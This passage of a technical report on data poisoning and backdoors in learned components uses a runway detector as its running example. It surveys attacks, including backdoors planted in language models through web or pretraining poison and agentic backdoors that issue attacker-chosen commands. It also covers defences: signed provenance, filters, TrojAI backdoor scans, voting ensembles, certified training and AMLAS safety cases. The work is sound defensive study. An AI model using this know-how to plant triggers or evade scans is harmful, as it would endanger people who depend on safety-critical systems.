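| Targeted | Fails on a few inputs the attacker chose | Misses the runway at one airport | Only if the tests include that airport |
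| Backdoor | Fails whenever the input contains a trigger | Misses any runway with a certain object beside it | Only if the tests include the object |

Vassilev and colleagues call targeted and backdoor attacks "integrity violations", meaning that the model's predictions serve the attacker's purpose. "Integrity" in their term describes the model's behaviour and has neither of the senses this report uses for data.

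A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The attacker has to alter the training data and later get the trigger into an input, which for a camera usually means putting an object in view. Researchers have used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against facial recognition. The attacker can use the backdoor on almost any input, at any time they choose. Targeted poisoning requires no access at the time of use, but the attacker must decide in advance which inputs the model should get wrong.

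In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters an image slightly but keeps its correct label. Vassilev and colleagues note that clean-label backdoors typically require more poisoned examples than those that use false labels, but assume a more realistic attacker, since many people can contribute data without controlling its labels.

### Where the attacker gets in

NIST's categories describe powers, such as control over the training data, the labels, the model or the source code. A developer also needs to know where somebody could acquire those powers:

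| Way in | What the attacker could change | Would a hash recorded on delivery reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Public sources | Web pages or images, before the developer collects them | No |
| Labelling contractors | Labels, or the images returned with them | No |
| Storage | Any file, after delivery | Yes, if the attacker cannot also change the recorded hash |
| Pretrained models | Parameters, before the developer receives them | No |

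If the developer counts only changes made after delivery, only tampering in storage violates data integrity in the narrow sense. In the other three cases, the data is poisoned before anyone records a hash.

A pretrained model is one that someone else has trained on a large, general dataset. A developer can retrain just its last few layers on runway images, which takes far less data than training a model from scratch. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors designed to survive this kind of retraining on clean data. The runway team could therefore inspect every image it owns and still install a backdoor that came with the supplier's model.

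### From a patch on an image to the open web

In 2017 Gu and colleagues proposed BadNets, which Vassilev and colleagues identify as the first backdoor poisoning attack. Gu's team added a small patch to some training images and relabeled those images as a class of their choice. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class.

The training algorithm had worked normally. The patch predicted the label of every poisoned image, much as snow predicted bears. Because the patch appeared nowhere else, the model could learn to link it to that label without getting worse at classifying clean images.

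The BadNets attack required access to the training set. In 2023 Carlini and others examined whether an outsider could get that access through the web. Some large image collections are lists of web addresses, and developers download the images from the original sites. If a site's owner lets its domain expire, an attacker can buy the domain and put different images at the listed addresses. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, report that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M in this way, or about 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images.

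### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Security researchers used to express the amount of data an attacker must poison as a percentage of the training data. That made large models look safer, because even 0.01% of a huge dataset is a lot of material to plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

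Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave most of the larger models proportionally more text. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Gibberish does little harm, but researchers can measure it without any further training.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although those 250 made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller data set. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how often the attack succeeded.

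Adding clean data therefore does little to weaken the poison's effect. This is probably because clean examples do not contain the trigger, so they give the model no evidence against what it has learned about the trigger. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models need fewer examples to learn.

The researchers did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw language model into a usable product. In a related experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

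### What the 2026 experiments added

The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs seems to depend on the behaviour they want to teach. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 runs that fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on data poisoned to make it misuse software tools. A run counted as successful if the backdoor worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, however few clean examples accompanied them, and success became common from about 1,000. As Souly and colleagues had found, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, but the number needed was several times higher than the earlier figure of 250.

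In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor planted during a model's initial training survives later training on clean data. They poisoned 0.1% of the initial training text for models of three sizes, then used only clean data to train each one to operate a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the finished model issue a command chosen by the attacker in response to a trigger. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 93% of the test prompts, and the smallest for 13%. No poisoned model issued it on a standard set of ordinary requests. The poisoned models also scored about as well as unpoisoned ones on tests of ability, so Hu and colleagues conclude that such tests give "no hint" of the backdoor.

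When they also cut the poison sharply, to 2,500 documents, the weaker trigger's success rate fell from 20% of prompts to 1.4%. That amount of poison is still ten times what Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish. Each of these figures comes from a single training run, so the exact values are uncertain, but they are a reason not to treat 250 documents as a universal threshold.

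The evidence conflicts on whether larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. After clean fine-tuning, their smallest model kept about 40% of the resulting bias and their two largest kept less than 15%. In Hu's experiment, by contrast, larger models were more vulnerable. The type of behaviour planted may explain the difference, because ordinary training text can correct a general preference but rarely contains anything that would correct the response to a secret trigger. Graf's models were also mostly smaller than Hu's.

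Graf and colleagues estimated how easily an outsider could get poison into the data in the first place, by posting comments on other people's websites. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages in a sample of the web. In a simulation, 71.9% of planted comments survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters that developers use to remove poor material. The chance for a page chosen at random is the product:

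0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final collection would have to try about 190,000 pages. Software could do that, but Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live sites, and they note that some sites may have protections against automated posting that their method could not detect.

### Results on driving and medicine

Lane and runway detectors learn from labelled images, which attackers have fewer ways to reach than text on the web, but poisoning works on images too. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker et al., 2025) cites a 2022 study in which poisoning 1% of a lane detection system's training data was enough to create a backdoor that could make the system misread lane markings when a traffic cone came into view. A cone is a worrying trigger because it is cheap and looks normal beside a road. It is also common, so reasonably varied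 test drives ought to include some cones and trigger the backdoor, unless it responds only to a rare arrangement of them.

Newer driving systems and robots may use a world model, which predicts the outcome of each possible action. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) surveys attacks on these models and argues that accurate predictions alone do not show that a model is safe.

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulated attack on The Pile, a public collection of text that many developers have used to train language models. The researchers inserted false information about some medical topics and left other topics unchanged for comparison. Misinformation amounting to 0.001% of the training data was enough to produce models that could endanger patients.

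*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on insiders, because outsiders cannot edit the images and records that hospitals hold. Radiology technicians, pathology staff and data analysts can all add or change data as part of their jobs. In one scenario, an insider slips 250 altered images into a collection of a million, and the trained model misses early lung cancers in certain groups of patients. The numbers come from earlier studies, in which 100 to 500 poisoned samples were enough. However, Souly and colleagues used language models in their experiments on data set size, so assuming that the same few hundred would work in any collection of X-rays is an extrapolation.

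### Has it happened in service?

All the results above come from experiments or simulations, but Vassilev and colleagues list three documented attacks on real services. In 2016, Twitter users poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay within 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down. Around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to retrain its spam filter. Attackers also submitted variants of a piece of ransomware to the malware-checking service VirusTotal, causing it to misclassify that ransomware family. Unlike a model with fixed parameters, all three services were learning continuously from what the public sent them.

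There seems to be no confirmed case of data poisoning in a fielded safety-critical system. NIST's list contains none, and Abtahi and colleagues describe their eight hospital scenarios as projections, "not documented incidents". But the lack of known cases is weaker evidence that none exist than it would be for engine failures, because an untriggered backdoor causes no failure to investigate, and a triggered one looks like an ordinary wrong answer from the model.

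### Why a good test score says little about a backdoor

Suppose a trigger occurs naturally in one input per million. The chance that 30,000 independent tests contain it at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^30,000 ≈ 3%

| How often the trigger occurs naturally | Chance that 30,000 tests contain it | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 inputs | 95% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in a million inputs | 3% | About 3 million |
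| Never | 0 | No number is enough |

An attacker who designs the trigger will aim for the last row. In the other two rows, the team still has to recognise a triggered failure when it finds one. A test plan with 47,400 approaches allows one miss, so the team could mistake a single triggered failure for an ordinary error.

The sample-size calculation for the runway detector is still correct, but it covers only approaches like those in the test. How often a trigger appears in the test doesn't predict how often it will appear in service, because the attacker chooses when to use it. If an attacker puts the trigger object beside ten runways on the same morning, the detector could miss all ten.

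A test set can contain the trigger and still fail to reveal the backdoor. If the team randomly splits a poisoned dataset into training and test sets, some poisoned images will end up in the test set with the attacker's labels. The model's answer for those images is the one the attacker wanted, but it matches the label, so it is scored as correct.

The six data requirements for the runway detector don't solve the problem either. Poisoned images can meet five of them by coming from the right camera, filling every combination of light and weather, following the right proportions, matching their hashes and showing only their assigned runways. Under the remaining requirement, R4, a second annotator checks 2,000 randomly chosen images. The minimum of 3,200 training approaches gives about 1.9 million images. If 250 of them were poisoned, a number borrowed from the language models only for illustration,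 the sample would have a 23% chance of including at least one.

The annotator might then approve it. Han and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks. The annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned images in which the attacker had changed the picture but left the label correct. At that rate, the chance that R4 exposes any of the 250 falls below 4%.

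### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Testing a model's answers is an unpromising way to find a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that examining the model's parameters can fail too, at least when the attacker trains the model.

In one example, a bank pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model and keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can make tiny changes to an application, for instance to the last digits of the amount requested, and the model will approve it.

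To state this exactly, let the model's two possible outputs be 1 and −1. An honest training procedure returns a model h. The dishonest one returns a model h̃ and a key. With the key, the attacker can turn any input x into a very similar input x′ for which

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell h̃ from h. "Efficient" has its usual meaning in computer science, that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Goldwasser and colleagues prove two versions:

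| | Inspector can only query the model | Inspector sees all the parameters and training data |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two simple kinds of model built on random features |
| What the attacker tampers with | The finished model | Only the random numbers used in training |
| Assumption | Nobody can forge a digital signature | Certain problems, about lattices or about patterns hidden in random data, are hard to solve |

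A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. In the version that works for any classifier, the altered model reverses its answer if the input contains a valid signature. A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the altered model differs from the unaltered one. More testing does not help, because ordinary inputs practically never contain a valid signature.

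The other version is more troubling for assurance, because the attacker follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data. An auditor who repeated the training from the configuration records would start from the attacker's random numbers, get exactly the same model and confirm that the records were correct.

These proofs do not show that data poisoning is undetectable, because they assume an attacker who controls the training. Someone who can only alter the data has much less power, and Goldwasser and colleagues expect that a backdoor planted this way would probably leave statistical traces. Their proof that a backdoor can be hidden from an inspector who sees everything also does not extend to the deep networks used for most perception, and the cryptographic assumptions are standard but unproven.

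They discuss three ways to neutralise a backdoor without finding it:

- **Control the random numbers.** The customer can supply them and demand proof that the company ran the agreed computation. This suits a company that only rents out computers. It's harder if the customer is also paying for the company's expertise in designing the training.
- **Retrain the model a little.** The hope is that small changes to the parameters will break the backdoor, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that backdoors based on signatures can be built to survive this.
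- **Add random noise to each input.** This can wipe out the attacker's small changes if the customer knows roughly how large they are. An attacker who knows about the noise can make larger ones.

A camera's sensor noise may already provide some of this protection, because an attacker who places objects in a scene cannot set the exact value of each pixel. This limit does not apply to an attacker who can alter the digital image after the camera has taken it.

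According to Vassilev and colleagues, Khaddaj and others showed that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data without assuming something about the attack. If the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, Khaddaj and others' method can identify the images that carry it. But a natural feature, such as snow behind bears, could also be very strong, so an engineer who finds a strong feature still has to work out whether it is an attack, an accident or a useful clue.

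### Is poisoning a remote risk for closed data?

Many developers of critical systems could reply that most of this doesn't apply to them. An aircraft maker that films its own approaches, labels them in-house and trains its own network has no expired domains or comment forms in its supply chain. Vassilev and colleagues agree that poisoning attacks are hard to carry out in practice, because the attacker needs some control over training. A backdoor also requires somebody to deliver the trigger later. Someone who wants to make a single aircraft miss a runway could find simpler ways, such as dazzling the camera.

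For outsiders and a completely closed process, I would not expect a better argument than this one, and the evidence so far supports it.

Fewer projects have a closed development process than it first appears, because every part of the process must be closed. The maker may buy extra images, send them out for labelling or start from a pretrained model, and each of these brings in people it does not employ. Souly and colleagues note that developers often collect fine-tuning data through outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. They add that researchers have studied the practicality of this route much less than that of attacks through the web.

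The risk from insiders is harder to judge. If a few hundred examples are enough, one annotator could alter them during normal work, and careful curation by colleagues would probably miss clean-label changes. But Abtahi and colleagues rate their confidence in their insider scenarios as medium at best, and an employee who wants to do harm usually has more direct means. Poisoning would appeal mainly to someone who wanted to affect a whole fleet at once or cause harm long after leaving the company.

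The risk of poisoning depends on the system's purpose as much as on how closed its data are. Few people have both a motive to make airliners miss runways and a way to put trigger objects beside the runways. A weapon that recognises enemy vehicles faces an opponent with a strong motive and the resources of a state, who can easily deliver the trigger by painting it on the vehicles.

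## Provenance records, poisoning detection and provable limits

The developer of such a weapon can defend against poisoning in three ways. Records of where data came from make it harder to change anything unnoticed. Detection methods search the data or the finished model for signs of an attack. Some training methods come with a proof that a limited number of altered examples cannot change the model's answer. Record-keeping is routine engineering, detection works often but not reliably, and the proofs so far hold only for small models or come with serious drawbacks.

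### What signed records prove

*AI Data Security* (2025), from the US National Security Agency (NSA), gives the fullest official advice on such records. The NSA wrote it with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) lists defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure among the intended readers.

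The agencies use a two-part definition of data integrity. In general, it is the degree to which people can trust data because of their recorded history and their consistency with rules about related data. For data in transit, it means only that nobody has changed them unexpectedly. Neither part requires the data to describe the world accurately.

If the runway team followed the agencies' advice, its work would go roughly like this:

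1. When images arrive, the team checks them for errors and signs the data set with a digital signature.
2. It stores them in an append-only database, which accepts new entries but keeps the old ones, so that no single person can rewrite the history unnoticed.
3. An engineer who permanently crops or flips an image saves the result as a new entry, describes the change and signs it.
4. Before each training run, the team verifies the database's certificate. If the check fails, it stops the run and audits the whole database.

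Each altered copy takes up more storage. The agencies also accept that a team may need to delete old material, which a strictly append-only database does not allow.

A valid signature proves that the file has not changed since somebody signed it, and that the signer held a particular key. Access control limits who can make changes, but annotators need to write labels. An annotator who deliberately leaves out a runway is using access they were given, so the false label has integrity in the narrow sense and a valid signature.

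Signing a dataset can preserve poisoned data, as Wikipedia's snapshots illustrate. Wikipedia publishes a snapshot of its pages twice a month, at known times, so an attacker can insert false text just before the snapshot. Even if volunteers correct the page an hour later, the snapshot keeps the false version, and a developer who then signs it protects the false text against correction. The NSA and its partners cite an estimate that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. The agencies propose taking pages in random order or freezing edits until somebody has reviewed them.

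The same limit applies to lists of web images. If the person who compiles the list records a hash of each image, a developer can discard any image that has changed since. This defeats an attacker who buys an expired domain, for as little as $60, after the list appears. It doesn't detect an image that was already poisoned when it was listed.

Signed records are most useful after somebody discovers an attack. Suppose the runway team learns that one annotator took bribes. If annotators signed their own labels, the team can find every label that person made and every model trained on them. Without such records, it might have to relabel the whole collection.

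### Signed models, bills of materials and repeated training

Developers can sign a trained model in the same way. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool that hashes each of a model's files and signs the list of hashes. An airline could use such a signature to confirm that the parameters on its aircraft are the ones the maker released. The maker must sign the version it converted for the aircraft's computer, because conversion changes the files.

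A bill of materials lists what went into a product. For a learned component, it would name the data sets and their versions, any pretrained model and the training software. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for software bills of materials, now have fields for models and data sets. If researchers find poisoned data in a public data set, every maker with such a list can check within minutes whether its products are affected. The list helps only if suppliers fill it in truthfully and completely.

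Reproducible training gives stronger evidence that a model came from the data on record. An auditor repeats the training from the recorded data, settings and random starting values, then compares the two parameter files. An exact match rules out later tampering with the parameters, but it is hard to achieve because computers round each result, so the order of additions can change the total. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives a slightly different answer from 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3), and graphics processors do not always add in the same order. Developers can force a fixed order, but this usually slows training. Otherwise, the auditor has to accept small differences, and an attacker may be able to hide a change among them.

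The audit requires a second full training run, which reproduces the effects of any poisoned data and any backdoor that an attacker planted through the choice of random numbers.

### Pretrained models with undisclosed data

A company that buys a pretrained model usually cannot audit it this way, because the supplier does not release the data. The NSA and its partners want suppliers to certify that their training data contained no known compromised data, and they advise caution with any model that lacks such assurances. The word "known" greatly weakens the certificate, since a supplier who never looked for poison could sign it truthfully. The agencies therefore also want suppliers to describe their filters and show test results for them. They concede that filtering web-scale data is still a "best-effort endeavor".

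A buyer can gather other evidence in place of the data:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's signature | The buyer has the file that the supplier released | What the supplier trained it on |
| Supplier's certificate about the data | The supplier knew of no poison | Poison that nobody looked for |
| Comparison with the published network design | Nobody has added a hidden part to the network's structure | Backdoors in the parameter values |
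| Comparison with the original, if the supplier adapted a public model | Which parameters the supplier changed | Backdoors in the original |
| Backdoor scan | The scanner found no backdoor of the kinds it can recognise | Other kinds |
| The buyer's own tests | Performance in the conditions tested | Behaviour when a trigger is present |

The two comparisons come from Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*. They consider it fairly easy to check the network's design, because most models use well-known designs and a supplier would have to justify any deviation. They also found that backdoors are much easier to detect when the original model is available for comparison.

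Even together, these items are weaker than access to the data. For a function where a backdoor could kill someone, a buyer may do better to train a model from scratch, which requires far more data, or to add a monitor that can override the model. The monitor should not use the same pretrained model, because it and the model it monitors could then contain the same backdoor.

### Filtering poisoned examples

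A developer who has the data can search it for poison. The NSA and its partners recommend anomaly detection, in which software removes examples that differ statistically from the rest. They also suggest adding clean data to outnumber the poison, but this now looks doubtful as a defence against backdoors, because Souly and colleagues later found that extra clean data had little effect on backdoors in language models.

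Clean-label poison is hard to filter because each image looks normal and has the right label. Many filters compare the data with a reference set declared clean, so poison in that set can defeat them. Han and colleagues cite tests of five such methods, all of which collapsed when less than 1% of the reference set was poisoned. A single poisoned image among 100 made one method perform worse than chance.

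Their own method, SAGE, uses a much smaller reference set of 22 images. For a collection with ten classes, experts verify two clean images from each class and two poisoned ones. A neural network trained on a separate collection then measures how similar each remaining image is to each of the 22. The image's score is

g = Σ e^(τsⱼ) gⱼ / Σ e^(τsⱼ)

where sⱼ is its similarity to verified image j, gⱼ is 1 if that image is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and τ sets how much the closest matches count. SAGE removes the image if g is at least 0.5. With τ = 13, for example, an image with a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned images and 0.5 to all 20 clean ones scores 0.95, so SAGE removes it.

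Han and colleagues tried SAGE and several older filters on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training images. These are the average results for one targeted attack with 500 poisoned images:

| Filter | Images removed | Poisoned images among them | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| SAGE | 897 | 480 | 5% |
| EPIC | 20,174 | 60 | 5% |
| Deep k-NN | 225 | 39 | 10% |
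| Meta-Sift | 1,000 | 51 | 40% |

Across all the targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, SAGE found at least 96% of the poisoned images. It also wrongly flagged between about 0.6% and 1% of the clean images. Because clean images far outnumber poisoned ones, they made up between 35% and 51% of the images it removed.

The fall in attack success may not be entirely due to the filters. Deep k-NN removed less than 0.5% of the images, which should hardly affect accuracy, yet the model retrained on the filtered data was about 90% accurate, compared with 95% for the model trained on unfiltered data. The two models may have been trained differently, which could also have weakened the attack.

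SAGE did less well in other tests. On Tiny ImageNet, a larger collection with 200 classes, it found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, although attack success fell from 30% to 10%. Against four backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, it reduced success from 90% or more to between 13% and 46%. A trigger that works 46% of the time is still useful to an attacker. Another filter, FLARE, reduced success to 10% or less for three of the four attacks, but the resulting models were right only about half the time.

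The method also needs two confirmed poisoned images, so a developer who only suspects an attack cannot use it. Han and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who knows how it works. They acknowledge that such an attacker could make the poisoned images less alike, so that two known ones would reveal less about the rest.

### What a filter can take away

For a safety-critical system, a filter with a low false-alarm rate can still cause a serious loss of training data. A filter that wrongly removes 1% of the runway detector's 1.92 million training images discards 19,200. One combination of conditions, such as low sun on wet concrete in rain, has 30,000 images from 50 approaches. If all the discarded images came from that combination, it would lose almost two-thirds of its images.

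Anomaly filters probably raise more false alarms on rare conditions, because they look for unusual examples. Low-sun images are as much at risk here as from the script that deletes faulty files. The choice of reference images can make this worse. When Han and colleagues picked SAGE's clean reference images at random instead of taking two from each class, SAGE wrongly removed between 1,500 and 2,200 images instead of about 200.

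The runway team should therefore repeat its count of the combinations, as after any other cleaning, and have someone check what the filter removed before deleting it. If people cannot tell whether a rare image is poisoned, the team can replace it with a new recording from a trusted source. This requires another flight but keeps the condition in the data.

### Searching a finished model for backdoors

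TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA, studied for several years how a buyer can inspect a model without its data. It began in 2020, and Reese and colleagues published its final report in January 2026. The organisers trained many models, typically about half of them with backdoors, which they call trojans. Research teams practised on some of these models and submitted detection software. The US standards institute NIST then ran the software on models the teams had never seen.

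Most of the detectors used either weight analysis or trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistics in the parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models, when the inspector has similar models for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for a small change to the input, such as a patch on an image, that reliably produces a particular wrong answer. It needs much more computation but was arguably more successful, especially on larger models.

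The trigger-inversion tool ODSCAN inspects object detectors, the kind of model that finds pedestrians or runways. It takes a few hundred seconds per model, while older tools took an average of 50 hours. Its developers tested it on 594 models, 290 of which had backdoors, and it classified 94% correctly, compared with 61% for older methods adapted to the task.

Reese and colleagues mostly report ROC-AUC instead of false-alarm rates. ROC-AUC is the chance that the software scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. ODSCAN scored 0.93 in its harder round of tests. BAIT, a tool for language models, scored 1.00.

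Four detectors scored 1.00 on language models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. When the organisers tested them on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the worst result was close to guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors typically lowered scores by less than 0.05. Still, an attacker might well choose a weaker backdoor that is harder to find, because an enemy would gain a lot even if its painted vehicles escaped recognition only half the time.

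BAIT's success also depends on the kind of backdoor. BAIT searches for a fixed sentence that the model produces when triggered, and the test models had been given such sentences. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code has no fixed sentence to find. This may explain why Reese and colleagues still describe large language models as an unsolved problem.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice than in the tests, because far fewer than half of real models are likely to have backdoors. Suppose buyers scan 1,000 models, 10 of which have backdoors, with software that correctly classifies 94% of backdoored models and 94% of clean ones. It flags about 9 of the 10 backdoored models but also about 59 of the 990 clean ones, so around six in seven alarms are false.

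Some of these alarms point to real defects. An attacker could use a shortcut that a clean model has learned, such as the snow behind the bears, in the same way as a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts "natural trojans". ODSCAN reports that patches can fool ordinary object detectors more than half the time, while the triggers recovered from backdoored models often worked only 50% to 70% of the time. This overlap makes it hard to tell an attack from an accident. A safety engineer may not need to, because a runway detector that a small patch can blind is dangerous in either case.

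A scan also does little to help repair the model. In a test on street-sign classifiers, a simple method that deletes suspicious parameters left the attack working 24% of the time and reduced the accuracy of clean models to 51%. The best method tested left the attack working 7% of the time and kept accuracy at 96% or more, but its developers had trained it on 144 similar backdoored models. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can be certain a repaired model is clean.

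### Letting separately trained models vote

Detection software fails when an attack is unlike those it was built for. Partition aggregation, which Levine and Feizi proposed in 2020, gives a guarantee that does not depend on what the altered examples look like. The developer divides the training data into groups that share no examples and trains a separate model on each. In service, all the models vote and the system returns the most common answer.

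An altered example can affect only the model trained on its group, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose the winning answer has a votes and the runner-up has b. If an attacker alters k examples, the worst result is that k votes move from the winner to the runner-up. The winner stays ahead if

a − k > b + k, or k < (a − b) / 2

If 250 models vote 180 to 70, k must be below 55. Altering 54 examples would still leave a majority of at least 126 to 124, but altering 55 could tie the vote at 125 each, and the result would then depend on the rule for ties.

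The limit holds only if an altered example stays in its group. If the developer assigns examples by a hash of their contents, an alteration can move an example to another group and affect two models. The guarantee then covers only 27 altered examples.

The guarantee also covers backdoors, because the developer counts the votes on the input with any trigger included. It means only that training on clean data would have led to the same answer. If most of the models would miss a runway in low sun even when trained on clean data, the vote will give the wrong answer.

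The guarantee depends heavily on how the runway team forms the groups. If it assigns images one at a time, 250 poisoned images could reach all 250 models. If it keeps each approach together, an attacker can alter all 600 images of an approach and still affect only one vote, so the guarantee covers 54 whole approaches. The team could also put everything that one annotator labelled into one group, so that one dishonest annotator could change only one vote.

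However, each model learns from very little data. Dividing 3,200 approaches among 250 models leaves about 13 each, so no model's training data can cover more than about 13 of the 64 combinations of conditions. To withstand 250 altered examples, the number that was enough to poison Souly and colleagues' language models, the team would need at least 501 models in complete agreement, each trained on about six approaches. Running the models also takes a lot of computation. At ten images a second, 250 networks would have to process 2,500 images a second between them. Sosnin and colleagues likewise note that training and running so many models takes substantial computation.

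The usual way to train on so little data is to start from a pretrained model, but that would break the guarantee. If all 250 models start from the same pretrained model and it contains a backdoor, a single attack can change every vote. An error in a shared labelling tool can also change every vote.

### Bounding what training can do

Certified training gives a guarantee for a single model. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin and colleagues calculate a range for each parameter that contains every value it could reach under any permitted change to the training data. If the model gives the right answer for all values in those ranges, no permitted change to the data can alter that answer.

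At each training step, every example in a batch pulls a parameter up or down, and the training program moves the parameter by a small multiple of the average pull. Suppose the program limits each pull to between −1 and 1, uses batches of 100 and multiplies the average by 0.1. An attacker who alters one example per batch can change the average by at most 0.02, and so the parameter by at most 0.002 per step. After 1,000 steps, the parameter could be 2 away from the value it would have had without the attack. In practice this difference can grow faster, because the pull of each clean example also depends on the current parameters.

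The method is sound, meaning every guarantee it gives is true. It is also incomplete, because the calculated ranges can include combinations of values that no attack could produce. The ranges may become too wide for the method to certify a model that is safe.

Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, remove this looseness. They write the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one large optimisation problem. The solution is the worst attack possible, and therefore also the exact limit on the damage. They allowed an hour for each problem and used three small data sets:

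| Data set | Training examples | What the attacker may do | Share of data altered | Worst attack proved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (flower measurements) | 80 | Replace 8 examples with anything in a set range | 10% | Yes |
| Diabetes (progress of the disease) | 320 | Shift 50 target values by up to 0.5 | 16% | Yes |
| Halfmoons (artificial points in two classes) | 100 | Flip labels | Up to 5% | Yes, for up to 5 labels |

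In the diabetes test, the worst attack made the training error swing up and down instead of settling. With six or more flipped labels on Halfmoons, the program ran out of time, but it could still give a valid limit on the damage, though perhaps not the exact one. Letting the attacker flip a few more labels makes the problem much harder, because there are about 3.9 million ways to choose 4 labels out of 100 and about 1.2 billion ways to choose 6.

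The older incomplete methods could not guarantee any accuracy above 0% in any of these tests. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to the small data sets, in which each altered example has more influence.

These poisoning levels are far higher than the attacks in the previous section needed, but the models are tiny. Each is a single linear layer with at most ten inputs and about as many adjustable values, whereas the network that the MLEAP Consortium trained to find aircraft damage has 7 million adjustable values. Nobody could certify a runway detector this way today. For now, the exact method is more useful as a check on faster methods, since it shows how far their limits are from the true ones.

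Such a certificate also covers only one training run, with fixed starting values and a fixed order of examples. A developer who keeps the configuration records described earlier can meet that condition, but needs a new certificate after every retraining. The proof assumes that the attacker can alter only the data, so it does not cover the dishonest training company in Goldwasser and colleagues' example.

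## Putting data-integrity risks into a safety case

Signed records, poison filters and backdoor scans each support a limited conclusion about a learned component. Engineers have to combine these conclusions with the hazard analysis and test results, usually in a safety case. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, provides a structure for safety cases about learned components. Its argument about data contains no claim about tampering, so developers concerned about poisoning have to add one.

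### AMLAS from hazard to deployment

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the six stages of AMLAS. Each stage ends with a piece of argument, and together the six pieces form the component's safety case.

| Stage | Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component meets the safety requirements that the system's designers gave it | The arguments from all the later stages |
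| 2. Requirements | The requirements on the model keep the intent of those safety requirements | Expert review or simulation |
| 3. Data | The data are sufficient to develop and verify the model | Justification report, data generation log, validation results |
| 4. Learning | The developers built the model in a suitable way | Development log, internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The model meets its requirements on data its developers have not seen | Test results, and mathematical proofs where possible |
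| 6. Deployment | The installed component still meets the safety requirements | Integration tests, log of assumptions, plans for monitoring |

Engineers usually draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a kind of diagram in which they split each claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them directly. Other boxes hold the context, the assumptions and the reasons for each step. For every stage, AMLAS supplies a pattern, which is a diagram with blanks for the details of the project. In words, the pattern for the data stage is:

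- The data used to develop and verify the model are sufficient.
  - The data requirements make it possible to develop a model that meets its safety requirements. (Evidence: the justification report.)
  - The data meet those requirements.
    - They are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. (Evidence: a separate validation result for each property.)

The top claim covers three data sets. Developers train and tune the model on the development data and compare candidate models on the internal test data. Other people collect the verification data, looking for realistic ways to make the model fail, and keep this data hidden from the developers.

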